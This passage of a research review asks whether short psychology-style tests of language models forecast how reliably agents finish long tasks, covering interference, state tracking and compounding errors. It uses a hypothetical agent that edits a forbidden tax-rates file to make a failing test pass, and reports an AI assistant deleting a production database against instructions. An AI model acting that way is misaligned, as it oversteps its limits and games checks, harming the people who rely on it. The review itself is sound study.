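# Do cognitive tests of language models predict how reliably agents carry out long tasks?

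## The question and the terms it needs

Cognitive diagnostics for language models are short tests that researchers adapt from psychology experiments on memory, attention and self-control in people. Each test targets a single ability and takes a model seconds to complete. Language models now also work as agents, which means a program runs the model in a loop where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, sometimes hundreds of times before it finishes a job. On long jobs, agents break rules, use outdated information and make new errors that build on earlier ones. These failures resemble the lapses that the short tests measure, and the question is whether test scores predict them.

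### One long run and three ways to fail

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an old date library throughout an online shop's code, but never to edit `rates.py`, a file of tax rates that belongs to the finance team. The job takes about 200 steps. At each step the agent opens a file, rewrites some lines or runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still works. During the job, files change after the agent first reads them, and the tests that fail at step 90 differ from those that failed at step 40.

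At step 170 one test still fails, and the agent makes it pass by changing one line of `rates.py`, against its instruction. Researchers call it goal drift when such departures grow over the course of a run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case from real use, in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found milder violations in a benchmark of 7,400 small coding jobs. In jobs that involved moving or deleting files, agents on two open-source platforms altered unrelated files in 1% to 21.5% of cases, depending on the model and the platform. Those jobs were short, so violations can occur without a long run. A study of drift therefore has to show that they become more frequent as the run goes on.

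Outdated information causes a different kind of problem. For example, an agent renames a function from `parse_date` to `read_date` at step 60, and at step 130 it writes new code that calls `parse_date`, which no longer exists. Both names are in the text the model reads, and the old one occurs more often. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) traces some cases of outdated information to the instruction files that developers write for their agents. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. After the code changes, the agent's software still gives the model the old line as an instruction, while the model sees the current code only when the agent opens a file.

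The agent also has to keep track of how many files remain. It starts with 31 files that use the old library, converts 12, finds 4 more and converts another 19, which leaves 4. If it leaves the late discoveries out of its count, the count reaches zero, and around step 80 the agent deletes the library while four files still need it. Later steps then build on this mistake, because the agent writes workarounds for the resulting crashes and these become part of the code. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that gives an idea of the size of such effects. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of bug repairs in sequence, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier edits. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could solve from the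 correct copy.

### The short test for each failure

Leaving the forbidden file alone requires goal maintenance, which means continuing to act on an instruction while other material competes with it. Psychologists study this ability with the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word RED in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. They call lapses goal neglect (*Picture-word interference in language production studies*, 2023). *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 13 psychological tasks to text, including the Stroop task, where a written label replaces the ink. For example, the model is given the word RED with the colour label blue and asked for the label. The right answer is blue, and a model that answers red has responded to the word instead of following the instruction. The test in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) is closer to the coding agent's situation because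 the model has to solve a problem while obeying a formatting rule, such as writing everything in capitals.

The call to a dead function looks like proactive interference, in which earlier values of something make it harder to recall the current one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, test for it by giving a model a stream of mixed updates to several labels and asking for the current value of each. In one of their examples, a patient's blood pressure reads 120, then 128, then 125 at discharge, so the correct answer is 125. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which covers 39 models, reports that more than 97% of wrong retrievals showed no sign of doubt.

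Keeping count of the files is an example of state tracking, which means keeping a correct account of quantities or objects as updates arrive. *Beyond Completion* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this from the same group as *CogBattery*. For example, Alice starts with 10 points, gains 5, loses 3 and gains 7, and the model must give her score, 19, without writing down the intermediate steps. An error at any update carries through to the end, as the four lost files did.

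The link between each failure and its test is a hypothesis. An agent that edits `rates.py` may have lost track of the rule, but it may just as well have remembered the rule and given priority to fixing the failing code test. A Stroop item would detect only the first problem. Peng and colleagues list several possible explanations for the same low success rate: earlier edits have damaged the code, a long record distracts the model, the agent has lost track of its goal, or it has skipped a check. A Stroop item also requires the model to follow a rule for only one answer, while the agent has to follow the rule about `rates.py` for 200 steps.

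### What exactly runs, and for how long

When the coding agent edits a file, a language model works together with software that supplies tools, memory, plans and checks. Engineers call this software the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" only for the part that decides on the next action. But the word ordinarily means the whole working system, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

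A cognitive diagnostic usually tests the model alone, but an agent's reliability can also depend on its harness. Do and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three harnesses on the same kinds of code-writing job. An AI judge found that it missed the objective in 9.5%, 18% and 71% of cases, depending on the harness. A test of GPT-5 by itself yields one score, which cannot forecast all three results.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions in one run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-step trajectory in which an agent repaired a faulty file path. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it fixed the bug by changing one line, and it spent the remaining steps on tests that led to no further change. The outcome alone would show a success. A developer could learn only from the trajectory that an agent had edited `rates.py` and then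 changed it back.

Those 45 steps also show why the length of a run is a poor measure of the length of a task. The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires, however many the agent takes. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings, which are a lot of work but hardly depend on one another, with a database change that must pass through storage, server and client, each stage depending on the one before. Another common measure, the time horizon, is the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed rate, such as half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Success falls steeply as tasks lengthen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that in one domain the success of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% at the shortest of four settings to 7% at the longest. Such a fall alone does not show that anything like memory failed, since more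 steps also mean more chances for ordinary errors.

Agent reliability is how consistently an agent completes a task correctly over repeated runs and under varied conditions. It differs from capability. For example, two agents may each succeed half the time, but one always solves the same half of its tasks, so its users learn which tasks to give it, while the other has an even chance on every task each time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these agents. They divide reliability into consistency across runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean a limit on the damage a failure causes.

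### What it would take to forecast

Long runs are expensive, which is the main reason to want a forecast. According to figures Shi and colleagues collected in June 2026, a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, cost between $715 and $935 for three leading models. A longer-running benchmark cost up to $2,270. One pass reveals little about reliability, and ten passes at the lowest of these prices would cost $7,150 for one model in one harness. Changing a prompt would mean paying for new passes. *PACE* (2026) adds that an evaluation can take days, whereas short tests without tools are fast and cheap. Shi and colleagues save money by stopping a run once its outcome is clear, but this removes only 13% to 26% of the steps and still requires running the agent. A short test could give an answer before anyone has built the agent.

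Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a chosen outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. For the coding agent, the criterion could be the share of runs in which the new library works or the share in which `rates.py` is untouched. An agent can finish the library but break the rule against editing that file, so we learn little about one criterion by testing the other.

Most studies measure predictive validity across models, meaning whether the models that do better on the short test also do better as agents. An example with five invented models shows how this works.

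| Model | Interference test | General benchmark | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 85% | 45% |
| C | 65% | 79% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| E | 30% | 62% | 25% |

Five models make ten pairs. The interference test and the long tasks put eight of the pairs in the same order and two, B with C and D with E, in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

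τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

τ runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that, if there are no ties, τ is twice the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus one, so a τ of 0.6 means the rankings agree on four pairs in five. With so few models, reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.2. τ measures only order, so the developer can't use it to predict in how many runs out of a hundred the agent will edit `rates.py`.

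The general benchmark in the third column ranks the models in the same order as the interference test, so its τ is also 0.6. The interference test therefore doesn't improve the ranking for anyone who already has the benchmark scores. If the interference test had ranked C above B, its τ would have been 0.8, and it would have corrected one of the benchmark's errors. This gain is called incremental validity, which is how much a test improves the forecast beyond what is already known, such as general capability. Incremental validity is hard for a cognitive diagnostic to achieve, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

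Few studies measure both cognitive abilities and long-task reliability in the same models. *CogBattery* covers 54 models but compares them with human data, and Rabanser and colleagues examined 15 models on two agent benchmarks but ran no cognitive tests. Hou and colleagues note that earlier state-tracking tests lacked an outside criterion such as agent performance. Cognitive scores may not predict long-task reliability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that strong performance on sub-tasks does not reliably carry over to success on the whole task. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-horizon reliability.

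### Ranking, added information and cause

Discussions of cognitive diagnostics often fail to separate three claims. One is that the tests rank models in much the same order as agent results do. *Beyond Completion* supports a claim of this kind, reporting a rank correlation of τ = 0.612 across 20 models between scores on the state-tracking test and scores on ten agent tasks. Such a correlation can arise without any special connection between the two, because a larger and better-trained model may do better at both points puzzles and coding jobs. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

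A separate claim is that the tests add predictive information beyond general capability scores. Hou and colleagues checked this by holding constant the models' results on 100 general questions, and an association of 0.411 remained. They call this analysis exploratory. A revised version of the study, which used 18 models and a public tool-use leaderboard as the criterion, did not show that the tracking items predicted better than plain arithmetic. If the claim is false, a developer choosing a model can use a leaderboard instead of the tests.

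The claim that a weakness in the tested ability causes the agent failures goes further than either. Hou and colleagues ran control experiments, for example with one update instead of several, but these show what makes the test difficult, not why an agent deletes a library too early. To find that out, somebody would have to change how much state the agent must track, keep everything else the same and see whether the failures change too. A causal claim matters most to people who build agents, because they can use it to decide what to repair.

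A test can also measure a real cause of failure without predicting which models will fail more often. Suppose that weak goal maintenance leads agents to edit `rates.py`, and that the developer then sets the harness to block any change to that file. No model can now break the rule, so a Stroop score that would have predicted violations no longer predicts any difference between models.

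## Why errors in single steps might add up over long tasks

At every step, the harness gives the model a record of the run so far, which the model uses to choose its next action. By step 130 of the date-library job, the record holds the developer's instruction, the contents of dozens of files, the output of many test runs and the agent's own earlier messages. Anyone who expects cognitive tests to predict agent failures assumes that working from this record poses the same problems as those tests do.

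### What a long record has in common with a short test

In this record, the old function name appears more often than the new one, just as superseded values outnumber the current one in an interference test. The record also contains a postponed task, because the agent finds the four extra files while working on a failing test and has to return to them later.

The rule about `rates.py` is a single sentence near the top, and almost everything below it concerns getting the code to work. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* measured what happens to such rules in 4,416 trials with 12 models. The models obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation and 33% at turn 16, but over the same turns they kept obeying instructions that required them to do something. The proposed explanation is that a model that follows an instruction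 such as adding a signature to each reply keeps copying the examples in its earlier replies, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no examples to copy.

According to the argument for a link, a model that makes a certain error once in a hundred test items should make it about once in every hundred steps that pose the same problem. A 200-step run gives the model many more chances to make that error than a short test does. If one error can spoil the result, a small difference between two models on the test becomes a large difference in how often they complete the task.

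### What an agent can do that a test forbids

A language model can reread the earlier text in its input, unlike a person in a memory experiment, who must recall a list after it is taken away. A coding agent can also run a search command that prints every file still using the old library. But *LOCA-bench*, a benchmark for agents whose input keeps growing, starts from the observation that reliability often deteriorates as text accumulates, and that earlier benchmarks mostly tested a single retrieval from a long passage. Chen and colleagues point out that a harness can keep the input short during a task of many steps by summarizing the history as it goes, so a test of reading long texts may measure something that a long task never requires.

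Agents can also correct their own errors, which a test that scores one answer does not allow. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents later corrected 725 of them without help. They corrected 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within three. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 20.6% of those in which they corrected none and 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some. Easy tasks may allow both more corrections and more successes, so these figures do not show how much the corrections contributed.

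Weaker models repair fewer of their errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an AI judge found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only 18.74% of its faulty steps in customer-service and tool-use tasks. Repair also depends on the agent seeing a sign that something is wrong. If the coding agent calls `parse_date` after the renaming, the program crashes and the agent reads the error message. If it edits `rates.py`, the test that was failing now passes, and nothing in the record suggests a mistake.

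The agent can also keep notes outside the model. It can write the 31 file names to a checklist and tick them off, or let a script count them. A state-tracking score then matters only if the agent forgets to update or check the list.

### From one step to two hundred

A simple model shows how much small errors could matter. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability r, that the result of one step does not affect the next, and that a single error ruins the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability r × r, and H steps all succeed with probability

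r^H

To find the horizon at which the agent succeeds half the time, set r^H = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and points out that the horizon grows steeply as per-step reliability approaches 100%. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon from about 69 steps to about 693, even though the improvement barely shows on a test.

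| Per-step reliability | Horizon at 50% success | Success over 200 steps | Error-free test items needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | under 0.01% | about 60 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 13% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 82% | about 3,000 |

The model is easy to adjust for repair. If the agent makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects 54.8% of its errors, the share of steps with a lasting error falls to 0.45%, and the horizon rises from 69 to 153 steps. With the repair rate of Qwen3-8B it rises only to 85. Two models with identical scores on a short test could therefore have very different horizons because one of them is better at noticing its mistakes. (The calculation assumes that repairs cost nothing and that every error is equally easy to correct.)

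The exponent should also count only the steps that involve a conflict between old and new values. Most of the 200 steps in the date-library job, such as opening a file, don't. If only ten do, a model that gets 99% of such conflicts right has a 90% chance of passing all ten, and one that gets 90% right has a 35% chance. Forecasting from an interference score therefore requires an estimate of how often these conflicts occur in the job, which the test does not provide.

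### How many items a short test would need

The last column of the table uses the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If a model makes no errors on a test, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of items. For a 60-item test, that is 3/60, or 5%. A model with a 5% error rate would have a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of answering all 60 items correctly. This is just under the conventional cutoff, since statisticians rule out an error rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time.

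A perfect score on 60 items therefore shows with 95% confidence that the model's horizon is at least about 14 steps. The real horizon may be 14 steps or 10,000. A tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row to show with the same confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%, which means a horizon of at least about 693 steps. A single mistake among the 3,000 would raise the bound on the error rate.

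Test designers usually avoid perfect scores by making the items harder, for instance by adding more superseded values. This reveals differences between the models, but the error rate on the harder items can't be used as r in the formula because the conflicts in real work are easier. At best, the models rank in the same order on the hard items as on real conflicts, which researchers have to check by comparing test scores with agent results.

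### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions behind r^H with a task that requires almost no skill. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. For example, "alarm" (88) followed by "coach" (−31) gives a total of 57. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so its errors could only come from carrying out the instructions.

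The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant r of 0.99, that would have taken 69 turns. A one-turn test would have given five of the seven models nearly the same score, although the larger ones went considerably longer without an error.

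Part of the reason is that r fell during the run. Sinha and colleagues measured this by checking whether the model updated its previous total correctly at each turn, even if that total was already wrong. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, they then changed the model's earlier answers in the record. When they replaced them with correct ones, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which indicates that length alone reduces their accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of errors. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they too became less accurate when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to continue the pattern in its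 input, including a pattern of mistakes.

This contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, and it means a diagnostic run on a fresh model cannot detect the weakness. Separate tests of the component skills would also have missed it, because the models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

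Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Merely prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results because the checks contained errors of their own and used up the space available for input.

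In a variant where the leading models of 2025 received all the words at once, GPT-5 summed 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 summed 432. If GPT-5's steps were independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean one error in roughly 9,800 steps. A test would need about 29,000 items, all answered correctly, to establish an error rate that low.

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task is stricter than most work because they counted a run as failed after any mistake, even one the model later corrected. They also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that similar loops of repeated error accounted for roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They made these estimates by searching the annotations for descriptions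 that fit, and they acknowledge that judging whether a single step in such tasks is correct is subjective.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from coding. GPT-4's edits in the SWE-agent harness eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but so could difficulty, because hard edits are more likely to fail the first time. Sinha and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by inserting the errors themselves.

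### Nine models and a projection that needs care

Mittal, working alone, published a broader test of the compounding model in September 2026. The study analyses 10,664 trajectories across nine models, four task families, five horizons and three ways of handling the record. Success followed the geometric form r^H in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. Success declined most steeply in the one family where the model chose its own tool calls in a loop, as a real agent does. In that family, every model went from near-perfect success to almost none within 16 steps.

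Mittal concludes that a single number, r, determines how fast an agent fails. But accuracy per step in the same study fell from 0.58 to 0.44 over the trajectories, which complicates this conclusion. A success curve measured at five horizons can look geometric even if r drifts, so the good fit is weak evidence that r is constant. The drop in accuracy per step is consistent with the declining accuracy in the running-total task.

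The two studies found opposite effects from shortening the record. Mittal found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the model saw only a limited part of its history (a slope of −0.69 on a log-odds scale, against −0.44). Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. In the running-total task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, so shortening the record removes old errors without losing useful information. But an agent that can no longer see its instruction about `rates.py` is missing information it needs.

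Mittal also projects success rates for realistic task lengths: 0.42 for tasks as long as those in GAIA, which the study takes to be 8 steps, and 0.24 for production jobs of 100 steps. These numbers don't follow from the average r of 0.61, since 0.61^8 is only 0.02. No single r produces both, because 0.42 over 8 steps requires an r of about 0.90 and 0.24 over 100 steps requires about 0.986. The projection probably calculates r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then averages the results. For example, two hypothetical models with r = 0.99 and r = 0.23 have an average r of 0.61. Over 8 steps, the better one succeeds 92% of the time and the other almost never, so the average success rate is 46%. Over 100 steps, it is 18%. A few strong combinations can thus keep the average high, and 0.42 doesn't describe a typical model or task.

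Most of the nine models are old or small, and three other small models were excluded because they did not follow the required answer format. Agents built on leading models now complete tasks far longer than 16 steps. Shi and colleagues, for example, describe a 45-step repair, which an agent with an r of 0.61 would have almost no chance of completing without an error. These values of r are therefore a poor guide to current agents, although their accuracy may still fall during a run.

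### Whether the failure rate changes in real tasks

Software tasks rarely divide into countable steps, so researchers measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the compounding model to tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the results well. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

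If the failure rate is constant, the horizon at 50% success should also be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1, times as long as the horizon at 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original report, found it to be four to six times as long, so success declines more gradually with task length than the constant-rate model implies. In 2026 Ord revised his view and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, which would make long runs more reliable than that model predicts.

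*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate is not enough to conclude that an agent becomes more careful during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps in half of its tasks and 10% in the other half, and neither rate ever changes. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step. By step 21, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly on easy tasks and their average failure rate is 2.2%.

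Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If an agent succeeds half the time and all tasks are equally hard for it, two runs of a task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. The more often runs of the same task have the same outcome, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty. Large differences alone would make the curve very flat, so if the observed curve is steeper, the failure rate within tasks must be rising.

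Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's public data, and it did not clearly indicate a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data sets, it indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer set, the main analysis indicated a rising rate for nine of ten strong models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The method assumes, among other things, that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data cannot confirm either assumption.

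A rising rate would also have two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a run, as they did in the running-total task, or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. In the first case, a diagnostic given to a fresh model would overstate its reliability late in a run, while in the second, the model need not get worse during the run. Zhao proposes distinguishing the two by running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task and deliberately inserting errors.

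## What short tests of interference, state tracking and control find

Short tests are less realistic than long tasks, but they give the tester more control. The tester decides everything the model reads, asks one question and knows the right answer, so a wrong answer has far fewer possible causes than a failed coding job. The most detailed of these studies test interference by repeatedly changing the values assigned to the same labels until models report values that are long out of date.

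### A stream of overwritten values

In Wang and Sun's test, the model reads an instruction that names several labels, or keys, and then a stream of updates that repeatedly overwrites their values in shuffled order. In their example, the keys are visual art, tools and landform. The value for visual art changes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, with updates to the other two keys in between. At the end, the model must report the final value of each key (seascape, hammer and dune), without calculating anything.

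The streams in the test had 46 keys, each updated between 3 and 400 times. With 400 updates per key, a model reads 18,400 updates, of which only 46 are still current. The test covered about 35 models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with over 600 billion, and testing ended in May 2025.

Accuracy fell log-linearly, dropping by about the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Larger models declined more slowly. All models above 50 billion parameters started with perfect accuracy. By 400 updates, all but one of those between 50 and 150 billion had fallen to about zero, while the largest still had relatively high accuracy. Wang and Sun cite memory experiments in which people's recall levels off as outdated items accumulate, but they saw no levelling off in the models.

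The kinds of wrong answers changed as the stream grew. With few updates, a model that erred usually gave a value from just before the current one. With more updates, it gave much older values, and a few answers were words that had never appeared in the stream. At the highest counts, invented values became common, and many of the other errors were among the first few values the key ever had.

A stream with more updates is also a longer text, so Wang and Sun ran a version in which the length stayed the same. All 46 keys received 125 or 350 updates, and the number of keys the model had to report varied. As that number rose, accuracy fell much as it had when the length varied. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly 100% when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference lowers accuracy independently of length. Their control does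 not rule out an effect of answer length, since a model that reports 46 keys also has to write a longer answer.

The same result matters for forecasting because a coding agent calling the date function needs one current name, a situation much closer to the two-key condition than to the 46-key condition behind the main curve. The agent also faces few overwrites, since most functions are renamed once or twice in a job, not 400 times.

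Other details of the set-up also affect the scores. When the updates came in a regular order instead of a shuffled one, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. When each value consisted of ten words run together instead of one, accuracy fell below 40% for every model at only 20 updates per key. Models had to reproduce these strings exactly, so copying errors may explain some of that drop.

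### Telling the model to forget

Wang and Sun also tried to remove the interference with instructions. Inserting a sentence that told the model to forget all previous updates to a key raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. Wrong answers clustered around the inserted sentence because models often picked a value that appeared just before it. Another prompt asked models to say first which part of the text mattered. They correctly identified the end, but then reported the values no more accurately than before.

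Reasoning before answering did not help much either. In three of four comparisons, the model with reasoning was either no better or worse than the same or a closely related model without it. These comparisons stop at about 100 updates because the reasoning used up the output limit.

Wang and Sun did improve accuracy by inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end. In it, a user asks for the current values and the assistant replies with made-up ones, and then a new request introduces the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45, though its accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. Wang and Sun point out that the trick gets the model to disregard everything before the fake exchange, which doesn't help with tasks that need some of the older material. In the date-library job, the rule about `rates.py` would come before the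 fake exchange, so the model would disregard it.

### The first value and the latest value

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* used a similar stream with 46 categories and added the opposite question, asking models for either the latest value in each category or the first. Asking for the first value measures retroactive interference, in which later material makes earlier material harder to recall. Both questions followed identical text, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the question.

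When each category appeared three times, models averaged about 94% on both questions. At 300 appearances, they recalled 24.6% of the first values but about 3% of the latest. All 39 models with complete data did better on first values. Chattaraj and Raj compared the whole curves using an endurance score for each question, the area under the accuracy curve, which can reach about 188. The average gap between the two scores was 69.5 points. Cohen's d, here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across models, was 1.73. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

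In comparable experiments with people, new material usually disrupts old material more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that language models differ because each word in the input can draw on the words before it but not on those after it, so the earliest words influence the processing of everything that follows. They did not look inside any model to check this, which they list as a limitation of the study.

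The endurance scores put models in very different orders:

| Model | First-value score | Latest-value score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 156.1 | 120.0 |

OpenAI's o1 tied for the top score on first values but came 35th of 39 on latest values. The six models that Chattaraj and Raj classed as reasoning models averaged 178 on first values, against 150 for the rest, but their published scores on latest values average about 55, against about 91. Chattaraj and Raj therefore suggest reasoning models for reviewing documents and warn against them where a situation keeps changing, as in a long dialogue or live monitoring. They say this advice should first be checked in the intended application, which they did not do. The advice also fits poorly with the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues,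 where reasoning protected Qwen3 models from the effect of their earlier mistakes.

### Why there may be no single interference score

Across the 39 models, the two endurance scores correlated at 0.21, so a model's score on first values barely predicts its score on latest values. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.49. Chattaraj and Raj read the result as evidence of two separate mechanisms, though they concede that one process with two bottlenecks could also produce it.

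Chattaraj and Raj's latest-value scores agree better with Wang and Sun's latest-value scores than with the first-value scores Chattaraj and Raj collected on the same text. Twelve models appear in both Chattaraj and Raj's table and Wang and Sun's published ranking. The two groups' latest-value scores put 52 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order and 13 in the opposite order, with one tie (Kendall's τ of about 0.6). For the same models, Chattaraj and Raj's latest-value and first-value scores agree on 37 pairs and disagree on 28 (τ of about 0.14).

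The coding agent needs both abilities. It must use the latest name to call `read_date`, and it must follow a sentence from the beginning of the run to leave `rates.py` alone. A developer who wants a forecast would have to decide which score corresponds to which failure. Even then the match would be loose, because nothing overwrites the rule about `rates.py`, which only gets farther back in the context as other text accumulates.

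A τ of 0.6 between two versions of one test is also a reason to doubt that the test gives consistent results when repeated. If a fifth of the pairs change order when another group runs the test, its scores can't be expected to rank agents much more reliably. Some of the instability appears within a single study. When each category appeared 200 times or more, models tended to get either over 85% or under 5% of the latest values right, depending on the random stream they received. Chattaraj and Raj ran 5 to 50 streams per condition, but some averages never settled.

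Some of the published scores are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5 and o1 both score 186.4 on first values, although at 300 appearances o1 recalled every first value and GPT-5 only 38%. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B have identical scores on both questions. The overall gap between the two questions is too large to depend on a few scores, but a developer choosing between two models would have to rely on individual scores like these.

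The groups disagree on whether larger models resist interference better. In Wang and Sun's data, size and context window together explained 26% of the variation among 30 open models, and only size mattered. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in latest-value scores. They attribute the discrepancy partly to models that use only some of their parameters for each word, which makes their total size misleading. Their size figures for commercial models are also estimates, and their table lists GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, at the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

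The studies also disagree about invented values. Wang and Sun saw these increase sharply under heavy interference, but Chattaraj and Raj analyzed 9,753 errors on latest values and found that only 0.2% were words from outside the stream. In 56.1% the model gave an outdated value of the right category, and in 42.5% it gave no value. The finding that over 97% of wrong retrievals showed no sign of doubt therefore needs qualifying, because it appears to count missing answers as showing no doubt unless the model explicitly refused. A harness can easily detect a missing value and ask again, but it can't detect an outdated function name this way, because the name looks like any other until the code runs.

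### What the interference studies claim about agents

Neither group ran an agent, but Wang and Sun draw conclusions about agents in a shorter version of their paper, presented at a 2026 workshop on trustworthy agents. In its abstract, they state that proactive interference corrupts state tracking over long horizons and that dependable agents need explicit control over memory. They also describe a failure in which models know the right plan for finding the last value but cannot carry it out.

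The study did measure the gap between knowing and doing within its key-value test, where models correctly said that the answer was at the end and then gave an older one. The abstract adds that execution gets less reliable with "task complexity", but this means more values in the stream, not a coding job with more files or more interdependent stages.

There is indirect evidence that memory control is needed. The fake exchange raised accuracy, so separating old material from new helps a model that has to answer from a single long text. Whether it would help an agent depends on how much of the old material the agent still needs.

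The claim about long horizons is an inference, and it holds only if an agent's record contains many competing values for the same thing, the agent answers from that record instead of reopening the file, and the next test run doesn't catch the resulting error. The experiments provide no evidence on any of these conditions. The scores also cast doubt on the claim, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 120.0 on latest values and GPT-5 scored 99.2. A developer who relied on this test would give the date-library job to the much older and weaker model.

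Interference tests of this kind also don't test the arithmetic that other state tracking requires, because the latest value of a key is always stated in the text. In *Beyond Completion*, the model has to calculate Alice's total.

### Naming the colour of forty words

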